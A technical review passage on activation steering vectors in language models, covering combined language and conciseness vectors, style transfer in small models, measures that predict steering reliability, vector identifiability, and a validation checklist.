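The vector also helped when the prompt already set a limit. On 200 prompts asking for at most one to five sentences, adding it at a strength of 20 made the model keep to each limit more often. The strength did not correspond to a fixed number of sentences, so someone who wants exactly three would still have to ask for three in the prompt.

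Kang and colleagues tested length in four larger models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters. They took the difference in means over 540 prompts with and without a phrase such as "Be concise", and scored each answer by

conciseness = 1 − min(steered length / ordinary length, 1)

Answers were scored for brevity, with 0.5 for an answer half as long as the ordinary one, and this score was combined with relevance. The formula has no target length, so a relevant answer of five words scores higher than one of fifty. Steering worked in all four models when the layer and strength were chosen well.

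### Language and length together

Kang and colleagues added a language vector and a conciseness vector in the same run, each at the layer where it had worked best alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6. They compared this with a written request, "Answer in German. The answer should be brief." The pair of vectors generally did worse than the request in all four models, and results varied widely between languages. Llama-3.1-8B did worst and Qwen2.5-14B did best.

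The paper's own example of a success shows the drawback of steering. Asked how vaccination protects individuals and communities, and what herd immunity is, the steered Llama-3.1-8B wrote a short opening statement followed by "Kein Infektion: Kein Krankheit, keine Schmerzen" ("No infection: no illness, no pain"). The answer is short and in German, but it leaves out herd immunity, and "Kein" should be "Keine" both times.

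The results suggest that two vectors combine well when they are perpendicular. If two vectors of length 1 have a cosine similarity of c, adding the second at strength β also moves the hidden state by βc along the first. When c = 0, adding either vector does not move the hidden state along the other. The language and conciseness vectors were nearly perpendicular through most of each model but had a slight positive similarity in late layers. The pair tended to do worst relative to the language vector alone in languages where the similarity was further from zero.

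This explanation seems too weak for the results. If c were 0.1, the conciseness edit in Llama-3.1-8B would add 0.1 × 6 = 0.6 along the language direction, only 15 percent of the language edit. The overlap also appears in late layers, whereas both vectors were added in the first half of the model. Kang and colleagues note that the similarity is higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may reflect sequence length. Higher token counts could also lower the conciseness scores in those languages, but they would affect the written request as well as the vectors, so they can't easily explain the gap between the two.

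The language and conciseness vectors can evidently be perpendicular and still combine poorly. The language edit changes everything that later layers compute, so a conciseness vector made from English prompts may not work well on the altered states. Rebuilding that vector from prompts the model is already answering in German would test this.

The evidence for combining two form vectors in smaller models is more encouraging but narrower. Stolfo and colleagues steered Phi-3 Mini for length and a format at once, again at separate layers, and both improved compared with no steering. Adjusting the strengths during generation may also help. Scalena and colleagues set each vector's strength at every token by how much it changed the model's predictions, and report strong control over several properties with little loss of fluency in Mistral 7B.

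### Small models and plain requests

The studies of emotional tone, of informal register across languages, and of language and conciseness together all used models with at least 8 billion parameters. Tests of style on models with 1 to 4 billion parameters have been almost entirely in English.

Tran and colleagues set Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B the task of rewriting a text in a particular author's style without changing its meaning. They made one vector for each of four aspects of the author's style (tone, perspective, structure and figurative language) and merged them, giving more weight to parts of the vectors that were large and consistent across aspects. For each text, they raised the steering strength until the output began to repeat or failed to end, then lowered it.

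The table shows some of the results for the Llama model. The style score measures similarity to the author's writing, and the meaning score measures similarity to the original text. Each score comes from one of several embedding models used in the study.

| Method | Reddit, style | Reddit, meaning | Twitter, style | Twitter, meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple request with an example | 0.833 | 0.293 | 0.821 | 0.472 |
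| Request describing the register | 0.583 | 0.635 | 0.656 | 0.689 |
| Request describing the aspects | 0.558 | 0.597 | 0.634 | 0.678 |
| One vector for the whole style | 0.552 | 0.712 | 0.567 | 0.704 |
| Merged vectors | 0.676 | 0.681 | 0.763 | 0.551 |

The simple request scored high on style because the model copied wording from the example. The merged vectors came closer to the author's style than the other requests did on both sites, but they lost more of the meaning on Twitter. In a separate comparison using Qwen3-4B, people preferred the steered text to text from TinyStyler, a trained style-transfer system, in 61.6 percent of judgments, excluding ties. No one rated the steered text against the prompted text.

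The advantage may disappear when formality is the only attribute being changed. Tran and colleagues report in a footnote that their method beat prompting on a formality test but gained little over TinyStyler. In their conclusion, they more cautiously claim parity with prompting or trained systems when the style is a single attribute.

How well a small model follows a request for formality also depends heavily on the prompt. Yang and Carpuat (2025), in *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer*, used prompts alone to make Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite informal English sentences. A classifier labeled 47.6 percent of the results formal with a simple prompt, 34.7 percent when the prompt included an analysis of the register, and 88.6 percent with a contrastive version of that analysis. Human rewrites reached 92.1 percent and kept more of the meaning, scoring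 0.877 against 0.554 for the contrastive prompt. A vector that outperforms a simple prompt may therefore still do worse than a better prompt.

For other aspects of form, written instructions worked much better than steering alone. Stolfo and colleagues tested format instructions, such as writing only in lowercase, on Phi-3 Mini, two Gemma 2 models and Mistral 7B. Steering without a written instruction raised compliance from about 10 to about 30 percent. The written instruction alone produced compliance between 60 and 90 percent, and adding the steering vector raised it noticeably further in two of the four models.

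## Why one vector works on some prompts and fails on others

An average effect can hide prompts on which steering does the opposite of what the researcher intended. If a vector moves seven prompts out of ten by 2 units in the intended direction and the other three by 1 unit against it, the average shift is still 1.1 units in the intended direction. Most research on such failures uses multiple-choice questions about a model's opinions and personality, so its findings may not fully apply to language and register.

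### Samples that shift the wrong way

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset covers one behaviour. One question, for example, offers the model 10 dollars now or 100 dollars after a week. For each dataset, they made a difference-in-means vector from 250 questions, added it at layer 13 with a strength of 1, and tested it on 500 others. On each test question they measured

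m = logit(answer that shows the behaviour) − logit(other answer)

effect = m(steered) − m(unsteered)

A sample shifts the wrong way if its effect is negative, even if the model's answer stays the same. For example, if m falls from 2.2 to 1.7, the chance of the wanted answer drops from 90 to 85 percent, counting only the two answers being compared. If m rises from −3 to −1, the sample shifts the right way, although the model would still pick the other answer 73 percent of the time.

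One experiment compared vectors built from seven kinds of prompt. Some prompts already contained the answer, some began with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour, some began with five worked examples, and the rest combined these elements. The average effect was positive for all seven, and none was clearly the best. But between 29 and 43 percent of samples shifted the wrong way, depending on the kind of prompt. That share varied more between datasets, from 3 to 50 percent.

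Some samples shift the wrong way even where steering works well. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025), a master's thesis that extends the same experiments, reports average effects of 2.1 to 3.2 on the six datasets that were easiest to steer. An effect of that size raises the probability of the intended choice from 50 percent to between 89 and 96 percent. Yet 9.5 to 22.5 percent of the samples in these datasets moved the wrong way.

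Whether steering works seems to depend on both the behaviour and the vector. Vectors made from the same questions with different kinds of prompt often pointed in different directions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86. Even so, a dataset that was hard to steer with one of these vectors was usually hard to steer with the others. The pattern was much weaker for individual questions, where the vectors made from five worked examples often correlated negatively with the rest. Switching to a different vector may therefore help on some prompts where steering failed but cause failures on others.

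The answer format can also cause failures. Braun explains that earlier work by Tan and colleagues traced much of the variation to a bias towards particular answer tokens. If a vector meant to make a model more cautious also favours "Yes", it will help on questions where "Yes" is the cautious answer, but may make the model less cautious where the cautious answer is "No".

### Directional agreement

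The two studies looked for signs of trouble in the examples that make up the vector. Each pair of examples has a difference δᵢ, the hidden state with the wanted property minus the one without it, and the steering vector v is the average of these differences. Directional agreement is the mean cosine between the individual differences and the vector:

agreement = (1/n) Σ δᵢ·v / (‖δᵢ‖ ‖v‖)

Three example pairs have differences of (3, 1), (3, −1) and (−1, 2), which average to about (1.67, 0.67). The table shows how well each pair's difference agrees with this average vector, and the distance from its source state to its target state before and after steering with α = 1.

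| Difference | Cosine with the vector | Distance before | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | 1.00 | 3.16 | 1.37 |
| (3, −1) | 0.76 | 3.16 | 2.13 |
| (−1, 2) | −0.08 | 2.24 | 2.98 |

The vector moves the first two states closer to their targets and the third further from its own. The mean cosine, 0.56, does not show this, so the individual cosines are useful too.

In the 36 datasets, higher agreement went with larger effects and fewer samples steered in the wrong direction. Braun also compared the length of a typical difference with that of the vector, which is shorter when the differences disagree because they partly cancel when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector in the datasets that were easiest to steer, and more than four times as long in the hardest. If all the differences in a dataset had the same length, the mean cosine would be one divided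 by this ratio, or about 0.5 for the easiest datasets and under 0.25 for the hardest. So even in a dataset that steers well, a typical example points about 60 degrees away from the vector.

A low positive cosine can be harmless. Each difference includes details of its own sentence, and in a space with thousands of dimensions these details lower the cosine without reversing the shift. A group of examples with negative cosines is more worrying, because the vector points away from the shift those examples require.

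The cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference can make the pairs seem to agree more than they do, because each difference is included in the average. Even if n differences of equal length are all perpendicular to one another, each has a cosine of 1/√n with their average, which is 0.06 for 250 pairs but 0.32 for ten. Measuring the cosines on pairs that were not used to compute the vector removes the problem.

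A shared instruction can also make the differences between paired prompts more consistent without improving steering. In Braun's experiments, prompts that began with an instruction produced very consistent differences, and ten pairs were usually enough for a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one computed from the full data. But these vectors steered no better than the others. Part of the consistency probably came from the instruction itself, which was the same in every pair. Adding "Answer in French" to a set of questions could produce consistent differences for the same reason.

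### Separation along the vector

The second measure, the discriminability index d′, compares where hidden states with and without the property fall along the steering vector. It divides the gap between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups, as does Cohen's d, which Srivastav used to choose a language axis.

Suppose the group averages lie at −1 and 1, and both groups follow a normal distribution. If the standard deviation is 0.5, d′ is 4, and about 2 percent of states fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. If the standard deviation is 2, d′ is 1, and 31 percent do. Adding the vector moves every state by 2. In the second case, this still leaves many source states short of the midpoint, while others that started beyond the target average move even further past it.

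Separation along the vector is a stricter test than whether a classifier can tell the groups apart. In one dataset that steered badly, the groups overlapped heavily along the difference in means, but Braun used LDA to find a direction that separated them without overlap. Across the datasets, the d′ values for these two directions were not significantly correlated. A perfect probe score is therefore weak evidence that a difference-in-means vector will steer well. Similarly, accurate probes made poor steering vectors in *CLaS-Bench*.

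### How well the measures predict success

Braun's two studies used a single model. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) tested six instruction-tuned models, three of them with 3 or 4 billion parameters. They used 38 multiple-choice datasets on personality, truthfulness and safety. They derived each vector from half of a dataset and tested it on the other half. They defined steerability as the slope of the average m against steering strength, so a higher value means the model responds more to the same increase in strength.

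Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR):

SNR = ‖v‖² / (V₊ + V₋)

Here V₊ and V₋ are the variances of the two groups, summed over all directions. The researchers also tested directional agreement and two measures of the shape of the data, manifold capacity and intrinsic dimension. Manifold capacity reflects how easily the two groups can be separated after the states are projected onto a few random dimensions. Intrinsic dimension estimates how many dimensions the differences occupy. The table gives each measure's correlation with steerability across all combinations of dataset and layer.

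| Model | SNR | Agreement | Manifold capacity | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.34 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.21 |

SNR accounts for between 48 and 67 percent of the variation in steerability, depending on the model. Its overall correlation with steerability was still 0.74 after the researchers removed differences between layers or, separately, between datasets. These figures are probably less certain than the number of data points suggests, because neighbouring layers of one model give similar results on the same dataset.

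To find out what the measures track, Bhattarai and Alhanai built artificial hidden states from one known target direction and many other features. The rank correlation with the cosine between the averaged vector and the true direction was 0.91 for SNR and 0.90 for agreement. Neither measure was strongly related to how many other features were active or how much the features overlapped. High scores therefore suggest that averaging has recovered the right direction, provided there is only one, as in the artificial data.

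*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found no such relationship for open-ended answers. The study steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours and used GPT-4.1 to score the answers. The scores had a correlation of −0.045 with the size of the difference between positive and negative examples. With 50 behaviours, a true correlation above about 0.25 is unlikely.

The two results conflict less than they seem to, because a large vector does not guarantee good separation. On Bhattarai and Alhanai's personality datasets, the numerator of the SNR, ‖v‖², had a correlation of only −0.03 with steerability in Llama 3.1 8B. Dividing by the variance raised the correlation to 0.70. The rank correlation for ‖v‖² was higher, at 0.49, so size had some predictive value. Bas and Novak also scored how strongly the steered answers showed a trait, not how much steering had changed them,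 so a trait that the model shows anyway could score well with a poor vector. Still, nobody has shown that SNR or agreement predicts success in open-ended text, where a vector must also leave the answer readable. In Bas and Novak's experiments, steering lowered average coherence from about 88 to 49 out of 100.

A predictor based on the logit lens has a similar limit. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured how often the lens ranked the correct next token first at each layer. Across 24 concepts with two possible answers, the rank correlation between the best layer's score and the strongest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In a more varied set of tasks, with different formats and numbers of answers, the correlation was 0.18 and not significant. The lens may also be a poor guide for output language, since patching changed the language in Llama-3.1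 at earlier layers than those where the lens showed the change.

None of these results shows that the predictors still work when the prompts change. Bhattarai and Alhanai tested new questions, but from the same datasets and in the same format. Braun applied vectors from seven kinds of prompt to one test format. The vectors performed similarly, but agreement did not predict which kind would do best. The measures also apply to a whole dataset, so they can't identify which prompts will fail. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) attempts this harder task, using the changes that steering causes inside the model to predict whether a response will succeed, ignore the concept or become incoherent.

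### Different vectors with the same effect

A vector that works on every test prompt may still not be the direction that the model itself uses. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour alone can never settle this. A vector is identifiable if no other vector, apart from a longer or shorter version of the same one, would produce the same outputs on all prompts and at all strengths. Their argument needs four premises, of which they state the first three as assumptions:

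1. The later layers respond smoothly, so a small edit changes the logits by approximately αJv. J is the Jacobian, a matrix that gives the change in each logit for a small change in each entry of the hidden state.
2. The prompts are varied enough to bring out different levels of the property.
3. Steering can affect the output, so J is not zero.
4. There is at least one direction n that doesn't affect the logits, so Jn = 0.

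Therefore J(v + βn) = Jv for any number β, so infinitely many vectors have the same effect as v, and we cannot distinguish them by their outputs.

The fourth premise is the weak point. A model with hidden states of 4,000 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has far more outputs than inputs at this step, so the shape of J does not guarantee that a direction with no effect exists. J also depends on the prompt, and n would have to have no effect on any prompt. In support of the premise, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that hidden states from 200 prompts varied noticeably along only 57 to 63 of 4,096 dimensions in Llama-3.1-8B and 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But pushing the states along a direction in which they seldom vary may still have a strong effect, and Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that they have not proved these directions to be the same as those with no effect. If each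 prompt supplied one hidden state, 200 prompts could have revealed at most 199 dimensions of variation.

They also tested the idea by adding a random perpendicular vector v⊥ to the steering vector v, with both vectors the same length. Automatic scores for traits such as formality and politeness mostly changed little, even on new topics and genres, although the logits changed a great deal. The table shows the distances between the next-token logits for two traits.

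| Model and trait | No steering and v | v and v + v⊥ | v and a random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, formality | 43.7 | 40.9 | 57.8 |
| Qwen, politeness | 53.1 | 53.0 | 73.1 |
| Llama, formality | 119.1 | 64.4 | 136.6 |
| Llama, politeness | 116.9 | 98.7 | 144.3 |

If v⊥ had no effect on the logits, the middle column would be zero. In Qwen, adding v⊥ changed the logits almost as much as steering did. Geometry alone would make the middle column smaller than the last, a pattern that Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise always holds. The vectors v and v + v⊥ are one vector length apart, while v and an unrelated random vector are about 1.41 lengths apart. If all directions affected the logits equally, the ratio of the middle column to the last would be 1/1.41, or 0.71. Qwen's two ratios are 0.71 and 0.72.

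The experiments therefore support the claim that clearly different vectors can get similar formality scores, but they don't show that the vectors are equivalent in the strict sense of the proof. Braun's results also support this weaker claim, since vectors with a cosine similarity as low as 0.07 performed about equally well on average.

This ambiguity can also explain why a vector fails on new prompts. Suppose that on all the test prompts the output depends only on the first of two coordinates, so J = (1, 0). The vectors (2, 0) and (2, −5) then have the same effect, 2, so testing on these prompts can't distinguish them. On a new kind of prompt with J = (1, 0.5), the first vector still has an effect of 2, but the second has an effect of 2 − 2.5 = −0.5, which pushes the output the wrong way.

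Venkatesh and Kurapath list four extra assumptions, any of which would make the vector identifiable:

- The hidden state is a linear mixture of statistically independent properties that do not follow a normal distribution. Independent component analysis can then recover their directions, though not their order or scale.
- The true vector is sparse, with only a few non-zero entries, and the researcher observes its effect on enough different outputs.
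- The property stays the same across several settings while the accidental cues change, so that only the true direction works in all of them.
- The vectors at successive layers are related in a known way, which rules out candidates that fit only one layer.

These conditions come from established mathematical results, and the paper does not test whether they hold in language models. For output language, the third condition is the easiest to apply, because a researcher can vary the topics, formats and source languages. Sparsity looks doubtful for switches to English, because Qian and Scherrer could not reproduce their vector with a few SAE features.

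Someone who only wants French output can still use steering despite these problems. But French output on the test prompts does not show that the vector is the model's "French direction", or that it will work on prompts unlike those tested.

### How far this applies to language and register

*ReCoVeR the Target Language* assumes that the hidden states of parallel texts differ mainly because of their language. If so, language should be easier to steer consistently than most of the behaviours in these studies. Caution, for example, has no equivalent of parallel texts, because cautious and incautious answers to a question necessarily differ in content. Language vectors built from whole sentences also avoid the bias towards "Yes" or a particular letter.

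In the earlier example with three sentences in English and Spanish, every difference was (0, 4), so the agreement is 1. The SNR is 16/(6 + 6), or 1.33. If the sentences covered a wider range of topics and the content coordinates were twice as large, the SNR would fall to 16/(24 + 24), or 0.33, even though the vector would be the same and work just as well. SNR counts variation in content as noise, so it is useful only for comparing languages or layers on the same set of sentences. Agreement and d′ are better suited to language vectors.

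The results for language steering only partly match the expectation of greater consistency. Qian and Scherrer's single vector switched most translations into English regardless of the sentence, but Chou and colleagues reported a success rate of 85.2 percent for French, which means 74 of 500 outputs failed. A language label can't show whether steering moved the failing prompts too little or in the wrong direction, because the output is in English in both cases.

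Many of these failures could happen because the vector pushes the model in the right direction but not far enough. Suppose that a vector adds exactly 4 to the log-odds of a French first word over an English one on every prompt. A prompt that starts at −2 ends at 2, which means an 88 percent chance of French. A prompt that starts at −6, perhaps because it asks about the wording of an English poem, ends at −2 and has a 12 percent chance. The vector has the same effect on both prompts, and a higher strength would fix the second. If the vector had lowered the log-odds instead, a higher strength would make French even less likely.

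An average over languages can also hide failures, as it did for the weak languages in *CLaS-Bench*. On maths problems, the language vectors that Kirtane and Huang tested beat random vectors of the same length by an average of 3.4 points across 12 languages, but did not beat them in two of those languages.

Register is closer than language to the behaviours in the multiple-choice studies. Formal and informal texts overlap, and rewriting a text in another register tends to change other things too, so agreement and separation are likely to be lower than for language. Even simple formatting can be hard to steer. Bas and Novak succeeded with double spacing, but steering towards capital letters often did worse than asking for them in the prompt.

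### Checking a vector before relying on it

These results suggest a check that takes fairly little effort, but the researcher has to repeat it for each model because a measure that looks good in one may not in another.

1. Collect about 300 pairs of examples on varied topics, and make the vector from half of them. In most of Braun's datasets, about 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector.
2. On the other half, compute each pair's cosine with the vector, and d′ for the two groups. Read the pairs with the lowest cosines to see whether they have a topic, length or format in common.
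3. For about 100 new prompts, write a short answer in the source form and the same answer in the target form. Record the log-probability of the target version minus that of the source version, with and without the vector. A prompt on which this number falls has shifted the wrong way.
4. Generate ten full answers to each prompt, and label each one as successful, unchanged or damaged.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 on prompts that differ from the original ones in topic, length and template, and compare the results with those for a random vector of equal length.

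The third step separates failures that need a stronger edit from those that need a different vector. If many prompts shift the wrong way, the researcher can remake the vector from examples similar to those prompts, or use separate vectors for different kinds of prompt.

The ten answers per prompt show whether failures are random or tied to particular prompts. The table compares two hypothetical vectors that each succeed in 80 percent of 1,000 answers. Vector A always works on 80 of the 100 prompts and never on the rest. Vector B has an 80 percent chance of success on every prompt.

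| | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 80% | 80% |
| Prompts with ten successes | 80 | About 11 |
| Prompts with some successes and some failures | 0 | About 89 |
| Prompts with no success | 20 | 0 |
| Success rate if the user retries once after a failure | 80% | 96% |

A report on a steering vector should therefore give the average, these counts, the share of prompts that shifted the wrong way, and a few examples of those prompts.
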